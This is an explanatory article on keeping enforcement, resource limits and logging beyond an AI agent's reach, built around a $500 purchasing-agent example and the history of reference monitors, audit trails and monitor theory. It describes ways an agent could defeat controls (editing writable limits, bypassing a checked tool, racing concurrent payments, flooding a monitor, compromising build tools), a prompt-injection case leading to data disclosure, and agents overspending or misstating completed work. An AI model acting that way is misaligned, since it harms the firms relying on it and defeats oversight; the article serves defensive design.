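# Independence of enforcement and monitoring in governing AI systems: reference monitors and audit

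## What it means for enforcement and monitoring to be independent

Independence of enforcement and monitoring is the principle that whoever stops forbidden actions, limits spending and records events should not depend on the party under control. That party, called the governed system, may be a program, an AI agent, a person or a firm. Security engineers have long applied the principle to programs, and accountants have long applied it to firms. It now matters for AI agents because companies have begun to let them spend money. An American Express spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company's developer kit gives payment credentials only to verified agents, and Visa has introduced credentials that let an AI agent pay without exposing the customer's card details.

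### A purchasing agent with a $500 limit

Suppose a small firm has an AI agent buy its office supplies and wants it to spend no more than $500. The agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot buy anything by itself. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, explains how the model acts through other software. The model produces a tool call, which is a request to use a tool such as a shop's search page or a payment service. The harness, the software around the model, carries out the request and returns the result to the model as new text. An AI agent is the model and the harness together, running in a loop until the task ends.

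The firm could put its limit in the agent's instructions, in a settings file or at the bank.

If the limit is a sentence in the instructions, the agent can exceed it by requesting a $600 payment, because nothing checks the request before the money is sent. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that instructions make violations less likely but cannot block an action that the agent attempts. The model may misread the sentence, or someone else may override it by prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent will read so that the model treats the text as an instruction. In one of their scenarios, a customer service agent opens a support ticket containing such text and then discloses account data.

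If the limit is a number in a settings file, the harness reads the number and refuses anything larger, so the $600 request fails. The agent must then change the number first, which takes only an ordinary tool call if the harness offers a tool for editing files and the agent may write to that file. Whether the limit holds therefore depends on privilege, meaning the permissions that an operating system or another authority grants to an account or program. The AI developer Anthropic documents both situations for its coding agent, Claude Code. An organisation can place settings in a system directory, and user and project files cannot override them, except in a few cases that make the rules stricter. A part of the Windows registry that ordinary users can write to does not count as an administrator's source.

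A sandbox puts the same kind of boundary around a running program by restricting the files and network addresses the program can reach. Anthropic's sandbox blocks writes to several of the agent's configuration files by default. Anthropic warns that file and network restrictions must be used together, because an agent under an attacker's influence could use a gap in one to defeat the other. The sandbox limits the damage from a successful prompt injection but does not stop the injection from succeeding.

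At the bank, finally, the agent would need the bank's approval for a larger sum or another way to pay. The *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, or AP2, a published protocol for purchases by AI agents, shows how such a check can work when nobody is present to approve each purchase. The user approves a signed mandate containing constraints. The agent later submits a specific payment with that mandate, and the credential provider, a role a bank could fill, compares the two before releasing the means of payment. The specification treats the agent as a potential attacker and requires this comparison to run in deterministic code, outside any language model. To raise the limit, the agent would need a new mandate with a signature that the verifier trusts.

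Even then, the rule must specify whether "$500" limits each payment or the total. AP2's *Payment Mandate* specification distinguishes a range for a single payment from a budget for repeated ones. Purchases of $300 and $250 both pass under a $500 maximum per payment. If $500 is the budget, the verifier adds each new request to all earlier payments and refuses the second purchase because the total would be $550.

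Independence also depends on who compares the agent's actions with its limits. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a company mistakenly authorises a procurement agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 in its access management system. The agent checked its limit only once, at the start of several days of negotiation, and closes a deal above the new limit. The agent could not change the stored limit, but the company still relied on the agent to apply it.

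### Enforcement, resource control and observation

Three functions are at work in the example. Enforcement means allowing, refusing or altering an action before it takes effect, as the bank does when it declines a payment. The rule that it applies is a policy. (Machine learning researchers use "policy" for something else, the pattern of behaviour that an agent follows.)

Resource control means deciding how much money, computing time, memory or network access a system may use. Setting the $500 limit was one such decision, and giving the agent a means of payment was an earlier one. A firm that watched only the agent's balance would miss some of what the agent holds. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) points out that a free account can give an agent new powers, and that a refund can restore the money while the credential that came with the purchase still works.

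Observation means watching or recording what a system does, whether or not anyone stops it. It usually produces a log, which software writes as events occur. In an audit, someone who reports to a third party later examines the records and the conduct behind them. The source of the records matters because an agent's account of its actions can differ from what happened. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which may end by stating that it has booked the flight, though the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Similarly, a firm that kept only its purchasing agent's summaries would have a record of what the agent said, but would need the bank statement as evidence of the spending.

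The functions also depend on each other. Enforcement at the bank depends on observation, because the bank cannot apply a budget without a record of past payments. Kaptein and colleagues argue more generally that a check that examines each step alone cannot find a breach that lies in the sequence of steps. An agent may be doing its job when it reads a confidential database, and also when it emails an outsider, but reading the database and then sending the email may be a breach.

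### Four senses of independence

People who call a control "independent" can mean at least four things, and a control may have one of these properties without the others.

**The governed system cannot alter the control.** The bank's limit meets this condition and a writable settings file does not. A rule, limit, measure or log that the governed system can change is an editable control. Whether a check inside the harness is editable depends on whether the agent can write to it. The word "harness" does not settle this, because its usage varies. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) defines the harness as the layer that limits and corrects the agent, whereas Anthropic counts it as part of the agent under evaluation. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, publishes an experimental example of an agent that edits its own harness, and for such an agent every limit in the harness is editable.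 Kaptein and colleagues call checks that run inside the agent's own process self-regulation, because nobody can update, audit or enforce them separately from the agent.

**Independent enforcement requires that the governed system cannot bypass the control.** A spending limit on one payment card, for example, does not restrict spending on a second card or purchases that a supplier invoices later. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) reports this weakness in a harness that inspects only the commands an agent sends through one tool, so the agent can avoid inspection by acting another way. The design therefore adds an operating-system sandbox. The reference monitor, computer security's classic model of an enforcement mechanism, must resist both alteration and bypass.

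**The control does not fail together with the governed system.** If the spending check runs on the same machine as the agent, one crash can stop both. The designers must then choose between letting payments through unchecked (failing open) and blocking them all (failing closed). A control can also share a fault with the agent without any crash. If a second language model reviews the purchases by reading the same web pages as the agent, text that misleads the agent may mislead the reviewer too, even though the agent can neither alter nor avoid the reviewer.

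**The governed system has no power over the people who run the control.** An office-supplies agent has little such power, but the firm behind an agent may have a great deal. AP2 defines five roles, including the agent and the credential provider, and allows a single entity to play all of them. The company that profits from the agent's purchases could then employ the people who maintain the check, even if the agent itself cannot tamper with it. Auditors face the same difficulty when the client appoints and pays them. It therefore helps to specify whom a control is supposed to be independent of.

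Human approval can have some of these properties without the others. An agent with no authority over its supervisor may still send more requests than the supervisor can read. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer with a lot of context to read and little time may rubber-stamp requests.

### The weaker claim and the stronger claim

Two claims about these arrangements are often made together. The weaker one is that enforcement, resource control and observation must each be beyond the governed system's reach. This claim doesn't specify where to put them, so the bank could hold the spending limit, the operating system could restrict the files, and a separate company could keep the log.

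The weaker claim allows the governed system to write rules, as long as it cannot loosen those set by a higher authority. *ActPlane* (2026), a proposal for enforcing agents' rules through the operating system, observes that most rules need context that only the agent has. It therefore lets the agent write them, provided that they do not weaken constraints from above. Anthropic applies a similar principle to one Claude Code setting, a cap on the model's effort level. A developer can lower the organisation's cap but cannot raise it.

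The stronger claim is that all three functions must also be in one layer, a part of the system with its own code and privileges that other parts can reach only through a defined interface. A reasonable argument for this is that a budget check needs the payment record, and that separate controls may each miss a violation that a single component with the whole history would catch. However, a fault in the shared layer could disable the limit and the log at the same time.

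*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a layer, called the Runtime Governance Layer, for AI agents that control robots. The agent proposes an action but has no authority to carry it out. Its request names a capability, such as grasping an object, whose description lists the permissions it needs and the risk it carries. An admission component checks whether the capability is allowed in the current setting. A policy component then allows, modifies, denies or escalates the request, applying limits on force, speed and retries. While the robot moves, a watcher compares its behaviour with the policy. A recovery component can pause the action or return the robot to a safe state, a human can intervene, and an audit component logs the whole episode. Enforcement, resource limits and observation all sit in this layer, outside the agent.

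Qin and colleagues prove that no request reaches the robot without passing both checks. Their proof assumes that the layer is the robot's only source of commands, which an engineer would have to establish for any actual robot. The checks can also be wrong, and in one tally of 507 unauthorised requests, the layer let 17 through.

The tests ran entirely in simulation, with 1,000 randomised trials for each pairing of method and task. The layer stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they began. Two rival designs that only filter requests in advance stopped the same share, but they detected none of the violations that arose during execution, while the full layer detected 61.3%. That 61.3% largely reflects the experimenters' decision to set the watcher's average sensitivity at 60%. When they removed the watcher, the layer detected no violations during execution but stopped just as many actions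 in advance.

This is a good argument for having all the functions. It is much weaker evidence for putting them in one place, because no rival design spread the same functions over separate layers outside the agent. The nearest comparison placed safety checks inside each capability and detected 35.1% of violations, but it also lacked external coordination. In very fast control loops, Qin and colleagues would leave safety to the robot's controller, because going through the layer could take too long. They also acknowledge that the layer can crash. Their design then fails closed, which may cause harm when an action is urgent.

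Other recent designs divide the work differently. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) uses one component to make decisions, four separate planes (network, identity, endpoint and data) to carry them out, and a single audit record to collect the results. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) assigns audits to an assurance layer separate from the runtime controls. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) spreads controls over six layers, on the grounds that each catches different failures and none is enough alone. None of these designs fully satisfies the stronger claim, though all three are compatible with the weaker one.

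Theory can show what follows if a control has a given property, and a machine-checked proof can show that particular code has that property under stated assumptions. Experiments can measure the effect of moving or removing a control, but only in the conditions tested. Statistical studies cover real auditors and firms, but have more trouble separating the effect of independence from other differences among them. Case reports establish that a kind of failure happens, and often how, but seldom how frequently.

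## The reference monitor in computer security

The standard model of a control that a program can neither alter nor bypass comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force. The study sets out the conclusions of a ten-member panel from universities, companies and government agencies.

### A user who can run any program

The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same computer at the same time. Usually it avoided the risk by clearing every user for the most secret data on the machine, which was expensive. Two Air Force commands told Anderson's panel that less than 1% of the data in their systems was classified, yet each had to secure the whole system. Anderson thought safe sharing might cut the cost of running computers with classified data by 20 to 40%.

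Guards, locks and encrypted telephone lines can keep strangers away from a computer, but they do not protect it from someone who already has an account and is allowed to write programs. That person can use the computer to look for a mistake in the operating system, the software that manages the machine and shares it among users. A single mistake may let them read other people's data or switch off the controls. Anderson called this person the malicious user, a term that covered both foreign agents and disgruntled employees, because the defence did not depend on the motive. An AI agent that can write and run code has the same opportunities, whether or not it has anything like a motive.

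The usual remedies were to patch known flaws and to have "tiger teams" attack a system to find more. Anderson thought neither was sufficient. Every tiger team he knew of had broken in, and a failed attempt would have shown only that one team had found no way in. He concluded that protection had to be part of the original design of whatever controls the running of programs, and that it had to limit each program to the data and other programs that an outside authority had allowed its user to access.

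### Subjects, objects and the access matrix

Anderson used the terms subject and object to state such limits exactly. A subject is anything that can use a resource, such as a user or a running program. An object is anything a subject can use, including data, programs, devices, memory and other subjects. The access matrix, which Anderson took from a paper by Graham and Denning, has a row for each subject and a column for each object. Each cell lists what that subject may do to that object.

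A small matrix for the purchasing agent with the $500 limit might look like this:

| | Supplier list | Spending limit | Payment log | Payment program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Purchasing agent** | read | read | none | execute |
| **Payment program** | none | read | read, write | none |
| **Firm's owner** | read, write | read, write | read | execute |

The agent can read its limit but cannot change it. If the agent's cell for the limit also contained "write", the limit would be a control that the agent could edit. The payment program has both a row and a column because it is a subject when it reads the limit and writes to the log, and an object when the agent uses it.

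The agent therefore affects the log without having access to it. This is safe only if the payment program records what happened, whatever the agent sends it. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) describes a general way to build such a program, the protected subsystem. Only the subsystem's own programs can reach its data, and outsiders can call those programs only at specified entry points.

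The matrix is also data, so a subject that could write to it could grant itself every other access right. This problem has its own body of theory.

### The three requirements

A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against the permissions in the matrix. Anderson used "reference monitor" for the concept and "reference validation mechanism" for the hardware and software that implement it. The security kernel consists of this mechanism's software and closely related functions, such as storing users' authorisations. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism.

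A reference monitor must be tamper-proof, because nobody can rely on a check that the governed program can rewrite. Saltzer and Schroeder explain how hardware can provide this protection. A processor register holds two numbers, a base and a bound. With a base of 4,000 and a bound of 1,000, the running program can use memory addresses from 4,000 up to 5,000, and the hardware refuses any other address. A program that could change these numbers would escape the limit, so the processor accepts new ones only while a special bit is on. An ordinary program can turn that bit on only by handing control, in the same instruction, to a fixed entry point in the supervisor, the privileged core of the operating system. The supervisor keeps every program's numbers in its own memory, which the same hardware stops the programs from accessing. Anderson found that the Burroughs 6700 computer, by contrast, left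 some of its descriptors (the entries that define what a program may access) open to user programs, which made it very hard to be sure that nobody had altered them.

The mechanism must also check every access, a property now called complete mediation. Anderson applied this to the operating system as well as to users' programs, reasoning that a program exempt from the check could do anything the check was supposed to prevent. Such a program becomes part of the security mechanism and must be tamper-proof and open to full analysis. Similarly, the firm has to trust the payment program in the matrix above because it can write to a log that the agent cannot touch.

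Finally, the mechanism must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because everything else depends on it working in all cases. The second volume of Anderson's study equates this with being able to prove the mechanism correct, as researchers did much later for an operating-system kernel called seL4. However, in the memoir *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer, one of the architects of the later US government criteria, calls it a misconception that a small program must be simple. Some companies had capped the length of each program module, so their programmers cut modules short and continued in the next, which made the code harder to follow. The government criteria therefore called for a simple organisation rather than a small size.

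Tamper-proofing and complete mediation correspond to two of the senses of independence in the purchasing example, that the agent can neither alter the control nor get around it. Analysability makes it possible to show that a mechanism has these properties. A very large mechanism might be impossible to alter or bypass, but nobody would be able to confirm it.

### Why GCOS III failed

Anderson tested the requirements on GCOS III, the operating system of the Honeywell HIS 635 computer. The machine had a bounds register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program had to rely on the GCOS supervisor to read a file or print a result, and most of GCOS ran with the bounds check suspended. The check therefore stopped applying when a user's request reached the most powerful code on the machine, which violated the requirement that every access be checked.

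GCOS did not meet the requirements for a reference validation mechanism, so its defenders could not claim on that basis that it needed no outside check. GCOS and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. To show that it was not tamper-resistant, Anderson simply mentioned that several penetration exercises against it had succeeded. He made similar criticisms of every other commercial system.

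Designers built systems this way because the supervisor needed access to all of memory, and the hardware of the time mostly allowed either full access or very little. Anderson adds that in most systems a service routine had no way to identify the program that had called it, so it could not restrict its access to that program's permissions. A mistake anywhere in the privileged code could therefore expose everything.

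Anderson thought that the same family of hardware, Honeywell's 6000 series, could run a secure query system if the system checked every request to the database and its users could not write programs. Someone could still have hidden a way in, known as a trapdoor, in the query system or the software beneath it. The demands on a control thus depend partly on what the governed system can do. An AI agent that can only look up prices and submit orders is easier to confine than one that can use a command line.

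### Principles for and against shared mechanisms

Anderson wanted to collect all security functions in one place so that people could verify them. Saltzer and Schroeder supported part of this with their principle of economy of mechanism, which calls for a small and simple design because ordinary use does not reveal faulty access paths and people have to find them by inspection. But two of their other principles favour dividing security functions.

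Under separation of privilege, a mechanism needs two keys to unlock it, which different people or programs can hold. A single accident, deception or breach of trust then cannot defeat it. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way. The firm could require both the bank and a manager to approve any payment over $200 by the purchasing agent, so that taking over one of them would not be enough to release the money.

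Least common mechanism is the principle that users should share as little machinery as possible. Any shared mechanism may carry information between its users, and it has to satisfy all of them. Given a choice, Saltzer and Schroeder would put a new function in a library that each user can replace rather than in the supervisor. This is an argument against a single layer that does everything, but it does not extend to the controls themselves, because a purchasing agent that could replace the spending check with its own version would not be constrained by it. Sensibly read, the principle means that a shared layer should contain the functions that the governed system must not control, and little else.

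Least privilege, the rule that each program should have only the permissions its job needs, applies to controls too. A component that only counts payments does not need permission to read the firm's email. If it has that permission, a fault in it can expose the email.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as warnings that a design may have a problem, not as absolute rules. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of the field, while simplicity and complete mediation had not. This matters for independence because a system can give every program few permissions and require two approvals for important actions, yet still leave paths that nobody checks.

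### What the Orange Book required of the audit trail

Schaefer recalls a time-sharing system at the System Development Corporation in the 1960s where the staff moved programs that rarely produced output into a slower queue. Users added pointless output to their programs to stay in the faster queue, and a few later modified the scheduling rules. The staff then kept audit logs and ran programs to monitor particular users. Since the hardware protected nothing, any program could access the audit files, and users found ways to stop or replace the monitoring programs. Schaefer believes the users only wanted to get their work done faster. But the staff could not rely on the records, the monitoring or the limits on computing time, because the people subject to them could change all three.

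The US government later made protection of the audit trail a formal requirement. The Department of Defense (1985) adopted the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, as a standard for rating computer systems. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* dates the first version to August 1983. From lowest to highest, the ratings are D (for systems that fail to meet any higher class), C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1.

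The Orange Book centres on the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the policy to hold. From class C2 upward, the trusted computing base must itself create the audit trail and protect it from modification, destruction and unauthorised reading. The trail must cover logins, the opening and deletion of files, and the actions of operators and of the administrators who run the controls. Each entry gives the time, the user, the type of event and whether the attempt succeeded.

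Class B3 connects monitoring to enforcement. The trusted computing base must monitor events that may indicate an imminent violation, alert the security administrator when they pass a threshold, and, if they continue, stop them by the least disruptive means. The system must also divide authority among staff by supporting separate operator and administrator functions, and staff can use a security administrator's powers only after taking a distinct step that the system can record.

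The Department of Defense's call for an "identified and unified collection" of controls only partly supports the claim that enforcement and observation belong in one layer. The trusted computing base is defined by what people have to trust, so it can include hardware, parts of the operating system and parts of an application. At class B3, it must consist of largely independent modules, each with the least privilege it needs. A design could meet that requirement with the check and the log in separate layers, provided both were inside the trusted boundary.

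There is also good reason to keep a copy of the log outside the trusted computing base. The Orange Book requires the audit trail to be protected against users, but someone who takes over the trusted computing base also takes over the trail. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that computer systems rarely used reliable records of a breach as a substitute for stronger prevention, because a clever attacker can undo records stored inside the system. A copy held by another organisation would at least preserve the entries received before the takeover.

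### Two purchases at the same moment

The best argument for keeping checks and resource counts together is timing. Suppose the firm gives its purchasing agent a total budget of $500, and the agent submits two $300 purchases at almost the same moment. One component checks each purchase against the budget, and another adds up payments after they go through.

| Step | Purchase A | Purchase B | Recorded total |
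|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads the total, $0 | | $0 |
| 2 | | reads the total, $0 | $0 |
| 3 | $0 + $300 is within $500, so it passes | | $0 |
| 4 | | $0 + $300 is within $500, so it passes | $0 |
| 5 | payment goes out | | $300 |
| 6 | | payment goes out | $600 |

The agent has spent $600 without altering or avoiding the check, and each comparison was correct for the total it used. The recorded total can also be wrong. If each purchase adds $300 to the $0 it read earlier, both will write $300, and the log will show half of what the firm has spent.

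Operating systems have long had faults of this kind. Schaefer lists seven classes of flaw from a 1976 study of operating-system security, including "asynchronous validation/inadequate serialization". Serialisation means making operations run one after another instead of overlapping. Saltzer and Schroeder gave a related warning about systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since.

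The remedy is to make the check and the record one indivisible step. Let L be the limit, S the total approved so far and x the amount of the new purchase. The mechanism does the following, and no other request can read or change S until it has finished:

- If S + x ≤ L, replace S with S + x and approve the purchase.
- Otherwise, leave S as it is and refuse.

If purchase A arrives first, then 0 + 300 ≤ 500, so the mechanism approves it and S becomes 300. Purchase B would then raise S to 600, which is more than 500, so the mechanism refuses it. If B arrives first, the mechanism approves B and refuses A. However many requests arrive, S starts at or below L and no approval can raise it above L, so approved spending never exceeds the limit. This assumes that every payment needs an approval and that each approval releases only one payment of the stated amount.

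The order of recording and paying within the step matters if the machine can crash. If the mechanism records the payment first, a crash before it pays leaves $300 of the budget unavailable until someone corrects the total. If it pays first, a crash before it records leaves the payment uncounted, and the agent can overspend later.

The need for an indivisible step supports the stronger claim that the functions must share a layer, but only for the check and the running total. The full log, with the reasons for each purchase and the supplier's replies, can go to another company a second later without weakening the limit.

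Even the check and the total can be split between services if the firm accepts some waste. It could give each of two payment services $250 of the budget. Together they could never approve more than $500, even without consulting each other. But both would refuse a $300 purchase, even with all $500 unspent.

### What the concept takes for granted

Anderson stated explicitly that the reference monitor depends on conditions outside it. The system must have correctly identified every user, physical security and communications must be sound, and the hardware must work.

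A mistake about identity makes the monitor apply the wrong row of the matrix. If the purchasing agent obtains the owner's password, the monitor will let it raise the limit, and the log will show the owner's name. If the agent can open a second account with another $500 budget, it can spend $1,000 without breaking a rule. Whoever issues accounts and credentials therefore has to be independent too. The same problem arises between machines on a network. Anderson warned that computers were accepting each other's messages on the doubtful assumption that the sender was secure.

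He worried less about hardware faults, since experience with large shared systems suggested that they seldom affected security. But a monitor running on the same machine as the program it governs can still fail together with it.

The policy may also be wrong. The Department of Defense observes that a system is secure only with respect to a specific policy, which comes from laws and rules outside the computer. If the owner types a limit of $5,000 instead of $500, a perfect monitor will enforce $5,000. Independence protects the rule from the agent, but someone else has to check that the rule is right. Some policies are also impossible for any monitor to enforce, however carefully people write them.

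Denial of service is a larger gap. Saltzer and Schroeder counted it as a separate kind of violation, in which an intruder prevents authorised people from using a system without necessarily reading or changing anything. Anderson's three requirements concern whether each access is permitted. They do not limit how many requests a subject may make, and a monitor that refused every request could satisfy them. The Department of Defense mainly emphasised preventing disclosure, though from class B1 upward it had testers look for ways a user could stop the trusted computing base from responding to others.

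This weakens the claim of independence. An agent that is allowed to call the payment program can call it a million times, and other users must wait while the monitor checks every call. If the monitor fails open under this load, the agent can bypass it even if the check itself has no flaw. If it fails closed, the agent can stop everyone else's payments. The firm needs to limit how much of the monitor's time each subject can use, and the agent must not be able to change that limit either.

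Every monitor also depends on the layers beneath it. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how far this dependence goes with the example of a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. He described a compiler that inserted a secret password into the login program whenever it compiled that program. When it compiled a new version of itself, it inserted the code that performed both insertions. Someone could then remove every trace of that code from the compiler's source, and the next compiler would still contain it. A person who read the source code of both programs would find nothing wrong.

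Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people who use untrusted tools. He added that such flaws get harder to detect at lower levels, down to the code inside the hardware. Thompson credited an Air Force critique of an earlier operating system, Multics, for the idea, and Anderson had already required that compilers either be free of trapdoors or produce output that people could check independently.

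A claim that a governed system cannot alter its monitor therefore covers only the layers someone has examined. An AI agent with no access to the monitor's code could still change the monitor if the agent maintained the compiler used to build it, so the agent's permissions on the build tools matter as much as its permissions on the monitor.

An annotation to Thompson's lecture points to a partial defence, described in a later doctoral dissertation, that uses a second compiler. An inspector compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler, uses the result to compile the same source code again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler bit by bit. An unexplained difference suggests tampering. The comparison is informative only if the same attacker has not altered both compilers in the same way, so the inspector needs a second compiler from somewhere the attacker could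 not reach.

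## What a monitor can enforce, and from where

A monitor can meet all three of Anderson's requirements and still be unable to enforce a particular rule. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which rules can be enforced by a monitor that follows a program step by step and halts it when it is about to break a rule. Security kernels, reference monitors and firewalls are all monitors of this kind. Such a monitor has a record of the program's steps so far and can inspect the next one, but it has no information about later steps or about what the same program would have done with different data.

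### Safety, liveness and halting

A run is the sequence of steps that a program takes, which may end or go on forever. Schneider derived three conditions that a rule must meet before a halting monitor can enforce it:

- The rule must judge each run on its own, because the monitor observes only one.
- Once a run has broken the rule, no later step may repair the breach. The program could stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a violation pass in the hope of a remedy.
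- Every violation must show after a finite number of steps, because the monitor has to halt the program at some definite point.

A rule that meets these conditions is a safety property, which informally means a rule that something bad never happens. More exactly, every run that breaks the rule does so by some finite point, after which no continuation can satisfy it. The purchasing agent's $500 budget is a safety property. Once the agent has paid out $600, every continuation of the run includes those payments and so breaks the rule.

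A liveness property requires something to happen eventually. More exactly, every finite run can continue in a way that satisfies the property. An example is the rule that an agent eventually files a receipt for each purchase. An agent that has not filed a receipt today may do so tomorrow, so the monitor never has grounds to halt it, and halting it would ensure that the receipt was never filed. In Schneider's commercial example, a monitor can stop a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except deliver the service, but the seller can obey by doing nothing.

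Some rules fail the first condition. For example, whether a confidential file influenced a message depends on whether the program would have sent a different message in another run, where the file was different. Monitors therefore enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding a program to send any message after it reads a confidential file. This prevents leaks through later messages, but it also blocks harmless messages.

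Schneider represents such rules with a security automaton, which has a set of states and a list of the moves allowed from each. This rule needs two states:

| Current state | Program reads a secret file | Program sends a message | Program does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing secret read** (start) | allow, go to "secret read" | allow, stay | allow, stay |
| **Secret read** | allow, stay | halt the program | allow, stay |

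Suppose the purchasing agent emails a supplier, reads the firm's confidential price list and then tries to email the supplier again. The automaton stays in its starting state after the first email and changes state when the agent reads the list. The new state has no transition for sending a message, so the monitor halts the agent when it tries to send the second email. The monitor has to store only whether the agent has read the list. But "sends a message" must cover every way of sending one, including typing in the comment box of an order form, and Schneider warns that some ways may be deep inside the system.

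Monitors cannot enforce even some safety properties. "No user waits more than ten seconds" is a safety property, because a violation occurs at a definite moment. A monitor cannot enforce it by halting the program, because the clock keeps running. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it. A monitor must therefore be able to control the events in its rule as well as observe them.

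Much of Schneider's result follows from the definition of the monitor. A mechanism that can observe only past steps and can only halt the program cannot enforce a rule that depends on future steps. The result is still useful because it separates faults that better protection would fix from limits that would remain under any protection. Schneider assumes that the program cannot write to the automaton's states or transitions and that every relevant step reaches the automaton, so the result does not show that monitors are independent.

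### Holding actions back

Schneider thought it made no material difference whether a monitor halted the program or replaced a forbidden step with an acceptable one. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) showed that the difference can matter if the monitor can withhold actions and release them later. Their monitor, which they called an edit automaton, can suppress an action the program attempts or insert one on the program's behalf. They required that its output always obey the rule and that it leave a run unchanged if the run already obeyed.

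Suppose the firm requires a filed justification for each order, and the agent usually files it after ordering. An order without a justification breaks the rule, but filing one later corrects the violation, so the rule is not a safety property. A halting monitor would have to refuse the order or risk a violation. An edit automaton holds the order while reporting to the agent that it has gone through, and releases the order and the justification together only once the agent files. Databases use a similar method for transactions, which take effect as a whole or not at all.

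Ligatti and colleagues proved that this method works for a class of rules they call infinite renewal properties. An endless run obeys such a rule exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do, so the monitor repeatedly gets a chance to release what it has held. The rule must also allow a program to do nothing, and a computer must be able to check the rule on any finite run. The class includes every safety property and some liveness properties, such as the rule that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. If every run ends, the class includes every rule.

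The method fails when obligations overlap without end. For example, a program can obey the rule that it must eventually close every file it opens, while always opening the next file before it closes the previous one. Some file is then always open, so the monitor can never safely release the actions.

This theorem is less of a restatement than Schneider's limit, because its proof has to construct a working monitor for each rule. Its practical reach is limited by the assumption that the monitor can convincingly simulate an action. Ligatti and colleagues give email as a counterexample. A monitor cannot simulate sending a message, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it, because the reply comes only if the message has been sent. The monitor also cannot insert an action that needs a secret key it does not hold. To have these extra powers, it must therefore stand between the program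 and the outside world and have the authority to act there, as a bank does when it holds a payment. A separate system that only reads logs has neither that position nor that authority.

### A monitor inside the monitored program

An inlined reference monitor is a set of checks that a tool inserts into a program before it runs. This conflicts with the idea that a control must have its own layer. Schneider describes an early form, software fault isolation, in which a tool edits a program's machine code so that it never tries to use memory outside its own area. Erlingsson and Schneider extended the method to any security automaton, with prototypes for Intel processors and the Java virtual machine.

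Their tool adds code before each instruction that matters to the rule. The added code looks up the automaton's current state, then either makes the allowed transition or halts the program. The tool keeps the state in new variables that only the added code can access. Although the monitor is now part of the program, the program cannot change or skip the check.

This independence comes from the rewriting. The system must run only programs that the tool has processed, and people have to trust the tool, much as they have to trust the compiler in Thompson's example. In return, checking can be faster. A monitor that had to step in from outside at every machine instruction would be slow, whereas the tool can analyse the program and remove checks that could never fail. For some rules, proof-carrying code needs no monitor. The program comes with a proof that it obeys the rule, and a small checker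 verifies the proof before the program starts.

Kaptein and colleagues seem to disagree, dismissing checks inside an agent's process as self-regulation. They add that an agent able to run code can write its own function for sending email and so avoid the email tool that contains the check. Both positions are right about their own cases, because a check's location matters less than who can change or avoid it. An inlined monitor would still work here only if the tool that inserts it also rewrote the agent's new function before it ran, and ordinary agent guardrails include no such step.

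### One decision and many points of enforcement

*The Flask Security Architecture* (Spencer, Smalley and colleagues, 1999) describes an operating system designed to support many security policies and to withdraw permissions it has already granted. Flask divides enforcement between a separate policy module, which decides whether to allow an access, and the components that provide services such as file access, which carry out the decision.

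These components save time by keeping copies of earlier decisions, but a permission may have changed since the decision was made, a danger Saltzer and Schroeder had pointed out. Spencer and colleagues therefore included a mechanism to keep the copies consistent with the policy. In initial tests, they found a modest loss of speed and a modest increase in the complexity of the code. The US National Security Agency later built the architecture into Linux, as Loscocco and Smalley describe in *Integrating Flexible Support for Security Policies into the Linux Operating System*.

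Rules vary between organisations and change over time, so it helps to keep them in one replaceable policy module. But enforcement has to happen wherever a program can reach a protected object. Putting all enforcement in the policy module would mean routing every file and network operation through it.

Schneider's theory shows that even the decision can be divided among several monitors if each enforces a safety property, because together they enforce all of the properties. For example, a file system can enforce the rules about files while a bank enforces the limit on payments, and each needs to be trusted only for its own rules. Adding a monitor may stop legitimate work, but it never causes a breach of another monitor's property, because halting more runs cannot violate a safety property.

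The division fails when a rule depends on events in different places. The file server can record that the agent has read the price list, and the mail server can detect that it is sending an email, but enforcing a rule against sending after reading requires both facts. Kaptein and colleagues treat such rules as central to agent governance. They define a policy as a function of the agent's identity, its path so far, its proposed next action and the state of the organisation. The function outputs a probability of violation, so the organisation still has to decide how high a probability it will accept.

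In one example, a bank has two agents, one advising on deals and the other trading, with a barrier between them to keep deal information from traders. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to the trading agent. Each agent acts within its own permissions, but the exchange may breach the barrier, and nobody could detect this from either agent's path alone.

Kaptein and colleagues argue that any policy that depends on the path an agent takes requires checks during the run. This is close to true by definition, because nobody knows the path before the agent takes it. But a firm can often replace such a policy with a stricter one that ignores the path. For example, ordinary access control can block an agent from using email at all, which prevents it from sending a message after reading a secret file. The firm then loses the agent's legitimate emails, so the case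 for tracking paths rests on usefulness as well as security. The paper includes no experiments that measure how much usefulness is at stake.

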